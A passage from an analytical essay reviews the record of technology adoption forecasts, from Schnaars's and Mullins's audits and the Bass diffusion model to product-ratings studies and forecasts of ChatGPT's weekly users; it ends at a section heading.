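Schnaars and his colleague Conrad Berenson published one of the earliest audits, *Growth Market Forecasting Revisited*, in 1986. They checked a sample of technology forecasts from the previous 20 years and found that fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. Schnaars's later book drew on corporate studies, business magazines and newspapers. About 20% of the forecasts were accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book. One of the failures was a 1972 forecast that moving sidewalks would be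 a $6 billion business in the 1980s.

This work is mostly about adoption, since it measures whether markets became as large as forecasters expected. But a sample of growth forecasts cannot include growth that nobody predicted, and a forecast would probably have counted as a success even if the market grew to ten times the predicted size.

Schnaars also counted products as failures if they succeeded only much later. In 1969 the Institute for the Future, which later made the videotex forecast, predicted in a study for AT&T that Americans would have 3 million picture telephones by 1985, generating $5 billion. If that was yearly revenue, each phone would have brought in about $140 a month. Very few customers wanted one. In 1968 an executive expected sales of fax machines to reach 500,000 within a few years, but sales were still just under 300,000 in 1987.

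*What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply* argues that many of these forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. Video calls and online banking eventually became common, although Schnaars wrote in 1989 that most consumers had no strong desire for online banking. Their later adoption matters little to a company that had to earn back its investment within a few years, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what people will eventually use.

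Albright's audit was mainly about invention. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked eight reviewers to score the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, compared with no more than about 50% in any of the other eight fields.

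Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, scored the same list. He concluded that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the end of the century and that another 25% were close. His result is similar to Albright's, though he already knew Albright's result when he scored the list.

Albright attributes the better record in computing to trends already visible in 1967, steadily rising capabilities and falling costs. Schnaars similarly thought that a consistent direction of change mattered more than its speed. Mobile phones benefited from the same trends, so a forecaster in 1984 had good reason to expect them to improve and become cheaper. But the trends did not show how many people would buy one, and early forecasts of that number were far too low, in one case by a factor of about 120.

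The American Defense Department paid for two larger audits. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) describes one, in which analysts scored about 310 forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

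Carie Mullins led a larger version in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises it. Her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. The team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

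Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied similar methods to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. She counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time across all subjects.

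Under this rule, the Institute for the Future's 1982 forecast for home information services would count as a success, because the rule allows it an error of more than five years. The FCC's 1994 forecast of mobile subscribers would count as a failure. The market reached the forecast level three years early, and the rule allows an error of less than two years for a six-year forecast.

The Defense Department audits are mostly about technological events, such as a machine reaching a certain level of performance. Fewer than a third of the forecasts in the 2018 study were about technology, and the rest covered subjects such as population, energy and the economy. Mullins uses flying cars to distinguish invention from adoption. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Her success rates combine forecasts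 of invention and adoption, so they are only indirect evidence about adoption.

Mullins's finding that forecasts are as likely to be early as late also rests on only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis, because she could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened. If forecasters expected most of the events in the other 187 forecasts too soon, the full set leans towards optimism. The similar finding by Fye and colleagues may also leave out events that had not happened.

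### Clients, planners and other forecasters

One plausible reason for high forecasts is that clients want large markets. Influencer Relations argues that technology makers demand forecasts and that many forecasters are advocates of the technology. Kenneth Kahn writes in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting* that product managers tend to overestimate sales to win approval for a new product.

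Forecasters who fear blame also have a reason to aim low. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* points out that a high forecast can lead a company to launch a product and lose money publicly. A low forecast may stop the launch, and then nobody learns what the product would have sold. With mobile phones, other companies went ahead, so the cost of a low forecast became visible. AT&T agreed in 1993 to buy the operator McCaw Cellular for $12.6 billion.

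Chan and colleagues (2003), in *Level and Persistence of Growth*, found that stock analysts' forecasts of companies' long-term profit growth were too optimistic and added little predictive power. Banks' forecasts of technology adoption have been more mixed. Morgan Stanley's forecast for internet users in 2000 was less than half the actual number, while Goldman Sachs's forecast for headsets in 2025 was more than eight times the actual number.

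Just taking part in planning a new product may also make people's forecasts for it too high. Tyzoon Tyebjee found this effect, according to Influencer Relations. Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre cited his work on the sources of this bias in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing* (1987), but wrote that little was known about how such biases affected marketing forecasts. *Harmful Effects of Mental Imagery and Customer Orientation During New Product Screening* suggests one mechanism. Managers who consider customers' needs often imagine the situation, and this biases their evaluation of the product.

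If this effect dominated, companies' targets for their own products would usually be too high. Twitter's target of a billion users was too high, but the first targets for all five streaming services were too low. However, companies may set public targets they are confident of beating, which would hide any optimism among their planners.

Forecasters may also copy one another, or hesitate to publish a number far from everyone else's. All five worldwide mobile phone forecasts from 1995 were too low. If each had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, all five would have been too low only about 3% of the time. This doesn't prove that the forecasters copied one another, because people who study the same data can make the same mistake separately.

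The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method partly to reduce group pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. The National Research Council cites a 1964 RAND study as an example. In the audit by Mullins, only 11 of that study's 61 scored forecasts succeeded. Almost all the expert forecasts whose events did happen came from this study, and those events happened on average about six years earlier than predicted, so anonymity evidently did not stop the experts from erring in the same direction.

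Psychological biases can make forecasts too low as well as too high. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) compared the forecasts in a study of medical devices with what had happened five years later. They found false positives and false negatives, and attributed both to the experts' biases.

### Plans that add up to more than the market

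*The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) argues that a large new market attracts overconfident entrepreneurs and investors. Each company expects to win a substantial share, and its plan may look plausible on its own, but together the plans can require more revenue than the whole market will provide.

In *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, Damodaran (2019) tests whether investors expected too much revenue from online advertising. He used listed companies' share prices in August 2015, along with assumptions about their profit margins, investment needs and cost of capital, to calculate how much revenue each company would need in 2025 to justify its price. Facebook needed $129 billion, and all the companies together needed $523 billion, even without private companies such as Snapchat. That total was 12% more than Damodaran's optimistic estimate of $466 billion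 for the entire online advertising market in 2025, so investors seemed to be paying for more revenue than the market would produce.

The market grew beyond both numbers. Industry estimates put online advertising well above $700 billion in 2025, and Facebook's parent company passed $129 billion in revenue in 2023. Damodaran was right that companies' revenues cannot add up to more than the market, but his estimate of the market was too low.

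Online retail around 2000 supports the argument better. More than two-thirds of the online retailers that were publicly traded in March 2000 failed, according to Damodaran, while American online sales kept growing. Investors had been too optimistic about most of the companies, even though the market was real. This kind of error affects revenue forecasts more than adoption forecasts, because a household can subscribe to several services and be counted by each.

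### Correcting for the missing products

Choosing which products to launch can make forecasts look biased even when forecasters are not. *From Noise to Bias* reports five experiments on how people select a new product, forecast demand for it and decide how much to produce. Participants' forecasts were right on average across all products but too high for the products they chose to launch, because they tended to choose products whose demand they had overestimated by chance. A second, independent forecast for the chosen product reduced the problem considerably. Companies do not launch the products with the lowest forecasts, so outsiders mostly see forecasts for products selected in this way.

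Looking back only at successful products creates the opposite impression. Suppose again that of ten products, four each end up in 80% of homes and six each end up in 5%. A forecaster predicts 35%, the average, for every product. The table shows how the forecaster's record changes as people forget the failures.

| Failures still in the sample | Total forecast divided by total outcome | Geometric mean of the ratios |
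| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The geometric mean starts above 1 because it gives every product equal weight and the forecasts for the six failures were each seven times too high. A shop selling all ten products would care more about the total, while an investor choosing one would care more about the typical error.

A similar calculation gives a rough correction for the real cases. For products that became common, the forecast ratios average about 0.7. This is a geometric mean that uses the middle of each range and leaves out revenue, single smartphone systems and single social networks. For videotex, 3D televisions, smart speakers, headsets and the metaverse, the average is about 4. If f is the share of products that disappoint, the average for all products is:

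0.7^(1 − f) × 4^f

The average forecast equals the outcome when f, the share of products that disappoint, is about 0.2. It is 1.7 times the outcome if half of the products disappoint and 2.6 times if three-quarters do, which is roughly the failure rate that Schnaars and Berenson found.

Probably more than a fifth of the products that forecasters expected to become common disappointed, though the true share is unknown and some of the forecasts that Schnaars and Berenson counted as failures may have been nearly right. Most of the new products in the survey by Vartanova and colleagues stayed uncommon, although few of them had been forecast to become common. Forecasts of mass adoption have therefore probably been too high on average, even though most forecasts for the products people now use every day were too low.

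## What predicted where adoption would stop

A forecaster who sees a product spreading quickly still has to guess where it will stop. Smartphones and smart speakers both spread quickly in the United States at first, but smartphones reached 91% of adults while smart speakers stalled at about a third. Forecasters have tried to predict where adoption will stop from early sales, surveys of possible buyers, the history of similar products and ratings of the product itself.

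### The Bass model

The marketing professor Frank Bass published the best-known model of first purchases in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that some people decide to buy a new product independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, while others are influenced by people who already own it.

Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. In a short period, the chance that one of the remaining people buys is proportional to p + qF. The constant p, the coefficient of innovation, is the part that does not depend on other owners. The constant q, the coefficient of imitation, sets how much existing owners add. Multiplying by 1 − F, the share who have yet to buy, gives the speed of adoption:

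dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The ceiling, m, is the number of people who will eventually buy the product, and mF is the number who have bought it so far. When p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation.

To find when yearly sales peak, multiply out the right-hand side to get p + (q − p)F − qF². This is largest when q − p = 2qF, or:

F = 1/2 − p/(2q)

Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, give the solution of the equation for a product that starts with no buyers:

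F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

F reaches its value at the peak when e^(−(p+q)t) equals p/q, so the peak comes at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q).

In 1990 Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged 213 published sets of estimates and got p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, sales peak after 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual buyers have bought. About 9% have bought after two years and 81% after ten.

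When first purchases peak, at most half of the eventual buyers have bought, so the ceiling is at least twice the number of buyers at that point. With the average values, it is 2.2 times that number. A forecaster who knew that first purchases had just peaked could therefore estimate the ceiling fairly well, but only after nearly half of the eventual buyers had bought.

For most products, 6.2 years is probably too short. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing lecture notes, gives average times to peak sales of 16 years in developed countries and 19 in developing ones. With the notes' average q of 0.51 for developed countries, p would have to be about 0.00015, or 1/200 of 0.03, for sales to peak after 16 years. Estimates of p may be too high partly because many sales records begin some years after launch, when the slowest period is over.

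Really new household products take an average of ten years to begin growing quickly, according to *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, a research review by Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014). Bass suggested waiting to use his model until adoption had reached 1% to 3% of its peak.

### The colour television forecast

Bass tested his model on eleven household products and found that it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. Those peaks had already happened, so his long-range forecast that American colour television sales would peak in 1968 was a harder test.

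Manufacturers sold about 6.2 million colour televisions in 1968, almost as many in 1969 and 5.3 million in 1970. Bass later recalled that it had been exciting to see the model "playing out in a dynamic marketplace", according to *Who Is Frank M. Bass?*, a profile from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers.

But sales recovered to about 7.3 million in 1971 and passed 10 million in 1973. Some of those sets were second or replacement televisions, which the model does not predict, so its forecast of first purchases may have been more accurate than it looks when compared with total sales. A manufacturer that had planned for sales to peak permanently in 1968 would still have built too few factories.

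Temporary drops like this are common. Goodwin and colleagues cite two studies in which sales of many products fell for several years after rapid growth and then recovered. Recessions caused some of the drops, and others came after the most enthusiastic buyers had bought but before the majority were ready. Someone who mistook the peak before such a drop for the final one would put the ceiling at about twice the current number of owners, which could be far too low.

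### Why fitted ceilings are too low

Forecasters can also estimate p, q and m together by fitting the model to a product's early sales. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, investigated why the ceilings estimated this way were often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. If a ceiling were a fixed property of a product, its estimate should not depend on when the data ended.

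The reason is easier to see if the Bass equation gives yearly sales, n, in terms of N, the number of people who have already bought:

n = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

The first term gives only the product of p and m, so a small market with many independent buyers can look like a large market with few. Forecasters can tell them apart mainly from the last term, which slows sales as the market fills. With the average values of p and q, this term reduces sales by only 6% when a tenth of eventual buyers have bought, and ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide a reduction that small. At the sales peak, the term reduces sales by 42%.

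In data on twelve innovations, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that when observed penetration rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the estimate of q fell by about 10%, and the estimate of p rose by about 15%. For example, a forecaster who estimated a ceiling of 40% when a product was in 20% of homes would estimate about 42% once it reached 22% of homes.

They then simulated sales from a Bass curve whose true ceiling they knew. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts, so the drift can happen even when the model is exactly right. In conditions like those in real markets, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low, so a true ceiling of 90% of homes would be estimated as 72%. The estimate of q could be 30% too high. Both errors were larger when the data were noisy, covered few years or ended far below the ceiling.

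This bias is far too small to explain the worst cases, such as the logistic-curve forecast that mobile phone adoption in the United States would level off at about 6% of the population.

Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed towards early or late buyers. Adding 20% to every fitted ceiling would therefore not be a reliable correction.

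When Van den Bulte and Lilien made their models more flexible for six innovations, the estimates drifted more, because each new constant had to be estimated from the same few years of sales.

More detailed data can make forecasts more accurate. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) modelled each household's decision to install solar panels in Austin, Texas. The model included the cost, the rebate, the expected savings and the number of neighbours who already had panels. On data not used to fit it, the model predicted installations more accurately than a Bass model did.

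However, a forecaster who makes adoption depend on price must also forecast the price. According to Goodwin and colleagues, Meade and Islam concluded in 2001 that this was why making the ceiling depend on such influences did not improve accuracy. The solar forecasters knew the rebates during their test period, but a forecaster looking ten years ahead would not know future rebates.

### DirecTV and the buyer survey

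A company launching a product has no sales data to fit a forecasting model to. In 1992, Bass and three colleagues forecast subscriptions for DirecTV, which was preparing to launch satellite television in the United States in 1994. Their method, described in *DIRECTV* (Bass, Gordon and colleagues, 2001), used both a survey and a comparison product.

The forecasters asked potential customers whether they intended to subscribe to satellite television, and asked managers whether it would spread more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, and the forecasters used its history to help set the shape of the adoption curve. They put the resulting values into the Bass equation to calculate subscriptions for each of the first five years.

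Cable was a reasonable comparison because satellite customers would also pay every month for more channels, but it was a poor guide to how many homes would eventually subscribe to satellite. About 67% of American homes with a television subscribed to cable in June 1999, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Satellite was unlikely to reach the same share because cable already had most of the customers.

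The forecasters judged their predictions "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. According to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*, the number of satellite customers grew over those years from 400,000 to 10 million, about 12.5% of the households that paid for television.

These totals cover the whole industry. DirecTV's main service had just over 4.9 million customers in spring 1999, according to Next TV's *DBS Eyes Another Strong Year*. If the forecast had meant DirecTV alone, it would have been about double the actual number.

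Other forecasters also did well. Around the time of the launch, media analysts expected 8 to 10 million satellite customers by 2000, according to Time's *Cable Gets Dished*, and the actual number was close to the top of that range. In 1999 some analysts thought the industry could reach 25 million customers within five years, and DirecTV and its main rival had nearly that many at the end of 2004. Satellite television may have been easier to forecast than most new products because people already paid for something very similar.

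The five-year forecast is also a weak test of whether the method can predict a ceiling. Satellite subscriptions grew until they peaked at about 34 million in the early 2010s, fewer than a third of American homes. They were at less than a third of that peak when the forecast period ended, so several different ceilings could have fitted the first five years equally well.

Before a launch, forecasters usually estimate the ceiling on adoption from surveys, along with population data and managers' judgment, but people often overstate what they will buy. One correction weights each survey answer according to what people who gave similar answers later did. Suppose 20% of respondents choose the highest likelihood of buying and 30% choose the next highest. With the example weights of 0.96 and 0.36 that Goodwin and colleagues give for these answers, the estimate falls from 50% of respondents to 30%.

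The weights come from earlier products, so they may not suit a very different one. Respondents also know little about a product they have never used, and many will decide only after hearing what their friends think of it. These problems are worse for newer kinds of product, and people are unlikely to know what they will buy in two to five years.

Asking consumers for more detail may improve forecasts. In a study that Goodwin and colleagues discuss, Van Ittersum and Feinberg asked students how likely they were to have bought a phone with satellite navigation by each of several future dates. After statistical smoothing, the forecasts were accurate up to two years ahead. But the study tested one product at one university, and the method stopped when half of the group had adopted, so it could not show where adoption would end.

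### How well comparison products work

The DirecTV test covered one product and five yearly results. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports a much larger test with American sales data on consumer electronics. It used 23 products launched before 1995 to forecast 21 later ones, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones, and compared the forecasts with 210 yearly sales figures.

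For each new product, they took p and q from one or more earlier products. To find the most similar products, they compared traits such as portability, price in days of average pay, threat from substitutes and usefulness to small businesses. They measured error as the average gap between forecast and actual yearly sales, expressed as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

| Source of p and q | Average error |
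| --- | --- |
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| The best single earlier product, chosen afterwards | 30% |
| The five most similar earlier products | 53% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53% |
| The three most similar earlier products | 59% |
| The single most similar earlier product | 65% |
| One earlier product chosen at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69–103% |

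Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Averaging several products helped much more, because their peculiarities partly cancelled out. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six products.

Averaging the three most similar products, instead of using only the most similar one, reduced the error for smartphones from 67% to 29%. But it increased the error for personal video recorders, which store television programmes on a disk, from 164% to 269%.

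All these errors would probably have been larger in practice. Goodwin and colleagues wanted to test whether earlier products could predict the shape of the curve, so they took the ceiling from each new product's actual sales. A real forecaster would not know the ceiling, and estimating it at half its true value would halve the forecast for every year.

The results were poor partly because newer products spread faster. Estimates of q were generally higher for products launched after 1995, and a formula based on the earlier products underestimated q by an average of 0.26. The internet may have helped people hear about products sooner, or prices may have fallen faster. A forecast based on an old product can therefore get the speed wrong even when the old product matches the new one on every trait on a checklist.

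Products from the same industry were not good comparisons either. Goodwin and colleagues examined published values of p and q for 54 products in five groups, ranging from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After they allowed for launch date, market size and the length of the data, the values did not differ significantly between groups, and products within a group could differ as much as products from different groups.

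Forecasters can also choose comparisons that make success look likely. In 2004 *Loppuraportti TeliaSonera*, a student project for the Nordic phone company TeliaSonera, used the adoption curves of the Sony Walkman and DirecTV to forecast the adoption of television broadcast to mobile phones. Both products had millions of customers, but broadcast television on phones never became popular, and Finland's network closed in 2012. Including videotex as a comparison would have made the forecast more cautious.

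Comparisons with earlier products can predict roughly the right level of adoption at the wrong time, as happened with high-definition television (HDTV). *High-Definition Television* (Bayus, 1993) compared three widely differing sales forecasts with the histories of earlier products. That year Technology Futures, which later made the 1998 projection of American mobile phone subscribers, produced its own forecast. It expected an industry standard by 1995 and HDTV in 1% of homes by 2000, followed by growth like that of colour television.

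Vanston, the firm's chairman, wrote in *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* in early 2003 that between 1% and 2% of American homes had HDTV. Vanston presented the forecast as a success, and it was close for 2000. But colour television, the comparison product, had gone from about 1% of homes to roughly 5% in three years, so HDTV was already falling behind. HDTV became common later, as prices fell and shops stopped selling older kinds of television.

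Simple averages also worked well for products in decline. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) tested several methods on 25 technologies that newer ones were replacing. An average of the 25 decline curves was about as accurate as the two best fitted models. Over short periods, a straight line through the last three observations was at least as accurate as any of them.

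### Predicting ownership from ratings

A forecaster can look for traits that distinguish common products from uncommon ones, instead of choosing a few similar products. Vartanova and colleagues tested this approach on the 65 products whose ownership figures show how rarely new products become common.

In 2022 the researchers surveyed 678 American adults. Respondents rated the products they recognised on how useful, enjoyable and easy to use people generally found them, and on how much people used them because others did or recommended them. The researchers then used an equation to predict ownership from these four ratings and the product's age. To test it, they left out one product at a time, fitted the equation to the other 64, and predicted the omitted product's ownership in 2022 and 2025.

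They repeated the test with ratings from two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Information used | Average error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Product age | 14.4 |
| Age and people's ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Product age was almost useless as a predictor, since many products had been on sale for over a decade and were still rare. An equation using people's ratings missed by 2.5 points less than guessing the average for every product. That comparison makes the ratings look more useful than they were, because the average is a poor guess when a few products are very common and most are rare. Guessing 9%, close to the median, for every product would have missed by about 13 points, only about one point more than the equation.

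The AI models' ratings were much more useful, but the models produced them in 2026, when it was already known which products had become common. The models had no access to the survey's unreleased ownership figures, but they could still have rated air fryers as easy to use partly because they had learned that air fryers were popular.

Vartanova and colleagues checked whether the products' known outcomes had influenced the models' ratings by comparing older and newer versions of the models. They collected ratings of 16 products launched in 2024 and early 2025, including some whose outcomes could have been in only the newer versions' training data. If those outcomes had influenced the ratings, the newer versions should have rated successful products higher and failures lower than the older versions did. The researchers found no such pattern. But the check could not cover the original 65 products,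 because their outcomes were already in both versions' training data.

The ratings of social influence are another reason for doubt. The two AI models largely agreed on this trait, but their ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Vartanova and colleagues think the models may have rated how widely people used each product. If so, the equation was partly predicting ownership from an estimate of ownership. When Claude supplied the four ratings, social influence had the second-largest weight, after ease of use.

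People's ratings may have a milder form of the same problem. Respondents in 2022 had also seen which products their friends owned, and someone who sees a product everywhere may assume it is easy to use. Neither set of ratings is equivalent to ratings collected before launch.

The ratings did not improve predictions of how ownership would change. Forecasts that assumed no change from 2022 to 2025 were off by an average of 3.2 points. An equation using only the 2022 ownership level and the product's age was off by 2.6 points, and adding ratings from people or either AI model left the error about the same. Most products changed little in those three years, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

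Current ownership can also differ from the level at which adoption stops. Between the two surveys, ownership of air fryers rose from 53% to 66% and of video doorbells from 25% to 37%, while ownership of wearable health monitors fell from 14% to 8%. An equation that correctly predicted all three ownership rates in 2022 would have been wrong as a forecast of later ownership.

A better test will be the 2027 predictions that Vartanova and colleagues have published for eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026. With Claude's ratings, the equation predicts that 1.0% of respondents will own a humanoid home robot called Neo and 4.2% a countertop cooking robot. With GPT-5.5's ratings, it predicts 0.4% and 4.0%. All the predictions are below 8%, so most will probably be close in percentage points if the products stay rare. Identifying a product that became common would be more impressive.

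### Which reference classes have the best record

The cases suggest a ranking of the four reference classes by how well they have predicted where adoption would stop. The ranking is a judgment, because nobody has tested the classes against one another on a fair sample of products.

| Reference class | Best starting estimate of the ceiling | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacements for a product people already own | Owners of the old product | Strongest, if the new version becomes standard |
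| Services on an installed device | Owners of the device, reduced by the share who will not want the service | Fairly good for all services together, poor for one company |
| New household devices | Ownership of many earlier devices, including failures | Good for the typical device, poor for any particular one |
| Products whose use widens as they spread | Everyone old enough to use the product | Weakest, because early users reveal little about later ones |

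Replacement products are the easiest to forecast because the forecaster can count the people who have the old product and estimate how often they buy a new one. This approach worked for digital mobile phones. For American smartphones, it roughly predicted the level at which adoption would stop but not how fast adoption would get there.

Also, many people will keep buying the old kind of product unless it becomes hard to buy or the new one costs little more. In the 2025 survey by Vartanova and colleagues, 74% of respondents had a smart television at home, but only 11% had a smart refrigerator and 6% a smart oven. Televisions without internet features had largely disappeared from shops, while ordinary refrigerators and ovens had not. Refrigerators also last longer than televisions, and smart ones had been available for fewer years, so their ownership may still rise considerably.

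The number of people who own the old product can predict sales of the new one well but greatly overstate use of its new feature, as happened with 3D televisions.

The number of people who own a device sets an upper limit on adoption of a service that runs on it, but only if the device can run the service well, which most phones in 2001 could not. The limit also fails when several people share a device, as many internet users did in the 1990s.

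The share of device owners who will want a service is harder to estimate. A service that people already pay for, such as HBO in Netflix's case, is probably a better guide than the number of homes with an internet connection. Forecasts for social networks as a whole were fairly accurate, but MySpace's collapse was a very poor guide to Facebook's future.

Most new household devices stay rare. The median of the 65 products surveyed was in 8% of respondents' homes in 2022 and 9% in 2025. A few of the products, such as steel straws, are not devices, but removing them would hardly change these figures. A forecast starting from 9% would have been close for smart locks and learning thermostats, which were each in 11% of homes in 2025, but far too low for air fryers.

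Early growth can justify raising the estimate for a device, but it does not show by how much. Smart speakers and virtual reality headsets did better than the median device but fell well short of most forecasts.

It is hardest to predict where adoption will stop for products whose use broadens over time, because their first buyers and uses differ from the later ones. A survey of possible mobile phone buyers in 1984 could not have measured demand for the phones sold later, and neither could a curve fitted to early sales.

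Population was a better guide to how many Americans would eventually have a mobile phone. But it predicts where adoption will stop only for products that nearly everyone comes to want, and forecasters have often been wrong about which products those are. Using population to forecast adoption of videotex in 1982 or the metaverse in 2022 would have made the forecasts even worse.

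## Forecasts of AI use since 2022 and what happened

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It was the first widely used product built on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material in response to a user's request, called a prompt. ChatGPT has a free version and runs on phones and computers people already own, so it could spread much faster than products that needed a new device.

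### A billion weekly users

In November 2024 ChatGPT had 250 million users, and OpenAI wanted to reach a billion within a year, according to GZERO Media's *Can OpenAI reach 1 billion users?*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hopes Apple Partnership Can Mark 1 Billion Users* cites a Financial Times report for the target and specifies that the 250 million were weekly users. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2025.

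The table combines counts from TNW, Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* and OpenAI's later announcements.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | 250 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
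| Late July 2026 | nearly 1 billion |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT had about 860 million users at the end of 2025, based on interpolation between the October and February figures, so the forecast ratio is just under 1.2. The target required growth of about 11% a month, and ChatGPT grew by about 10%. Twitter's target of a billion users was four times too high.

OpenAI has since confirmed that it passed a billion users. On 28 July 2026 The Information reported that the company was about to reach the milestone, seven months late. Three days later OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users", according to an AFP story carried by CTV News, but did not say whether it meant weekly users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, gives the figure as more than 1 billion weekly users.

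Even if the target had meant monthly users, it would have been met late. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*.

ChatGPT's growth slowed in late 2025, and a forecaster could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a sign that it was nearing a ceiling. A logistic curve through the user counts for February 2025, late August 2025 (about 730 million, by interpolation) and February 2026 levels off at about 960 million. ChatGPT passed that level within about five months. American mobile phone subscriptions similarly grew past the ceiling suggested by their slowdown of 1989 to 1991.

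OpenAI said at its developer conference on 29 September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). ChatGPT had taken about five months to grow from 900 million to a billion, then added 200 million in two months. Some of the recent growth may be seasonal, since students in many countries return to school in September. OpenAI may also have changed what it counts. Its July announcement referred to everyone its "models" reach, which could include people who use them through other products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts only adults who have sent a message in the past seven days.

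At least one outside forecast was far too low. MediaPost's *Stock Platform Predicts GAI Growth, Use* reports that the website Stocklytics expected nearly 350 million people worldwide to use AI apps in 2025. ChatGPT alone had more weekly users than that in February 2025, and about 860 million by the end of the year. The forecast ratio was therefore at most 0.41. Stocklytics evidently started from too low a count, as Morgan Stanley did with the internet in 1996. ChatGPT has already passed the 952 million users that Stocklytics forecast for all AI apps by the end of the decade.

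### eMarketer's forecasts for the United States

eMarketer, which also forecast social network use, published its first forecast of generative AI use in July 2023. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Usage to Grow Nearly 900% in 2023* (2023) expected 77.8 million Americans to use generative AI at least once a month that year, including 61.5 million who would use ChatGPT. It counted internet users of any age who entered a prompt.

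The ChatGPT forecast for 2023 was probably too high. Pew Research Center surveys found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. The 23% is about 60 million people, many of whom had probably tried it only once or twice. Teenagers would add some users, but perhaps not enough to reach the forecast.

eMarketer hardly changed its forecasts for generative AI as a whole. In 2023 it expected more than 100 million users in 2024, and eMarketer's *Generative AI hits 100 million user milestone in US* gave a forecast of 100.1 million in June 2024. For 2025, eMarketer's *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow* had forecast 34.0% of the population, or about 117 million people. In 2025 the firm expected more than 120 million by the end of the year, according to MediaPost.

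It changed its ChatGPT forecast more. In 2023 it expected a quarter of American internet users, about 77 million people, to use ChatGPT in 2024. By 2024 it expected only 67.7 million, according to Ecomhunt's *How To Increase Your Online Store Sales With ChatGPT* (2024).

eMarketer may have been wrong to cut its 2025 forecast for ChatGPT use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* cites an OpenAI finding that 30% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. eMarketer's original forecast amounts to about 28% of American internet users using it monthly. If the United States was typical of rich countries, even the original forecast was slightly too low.

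### What surveys found in 2025

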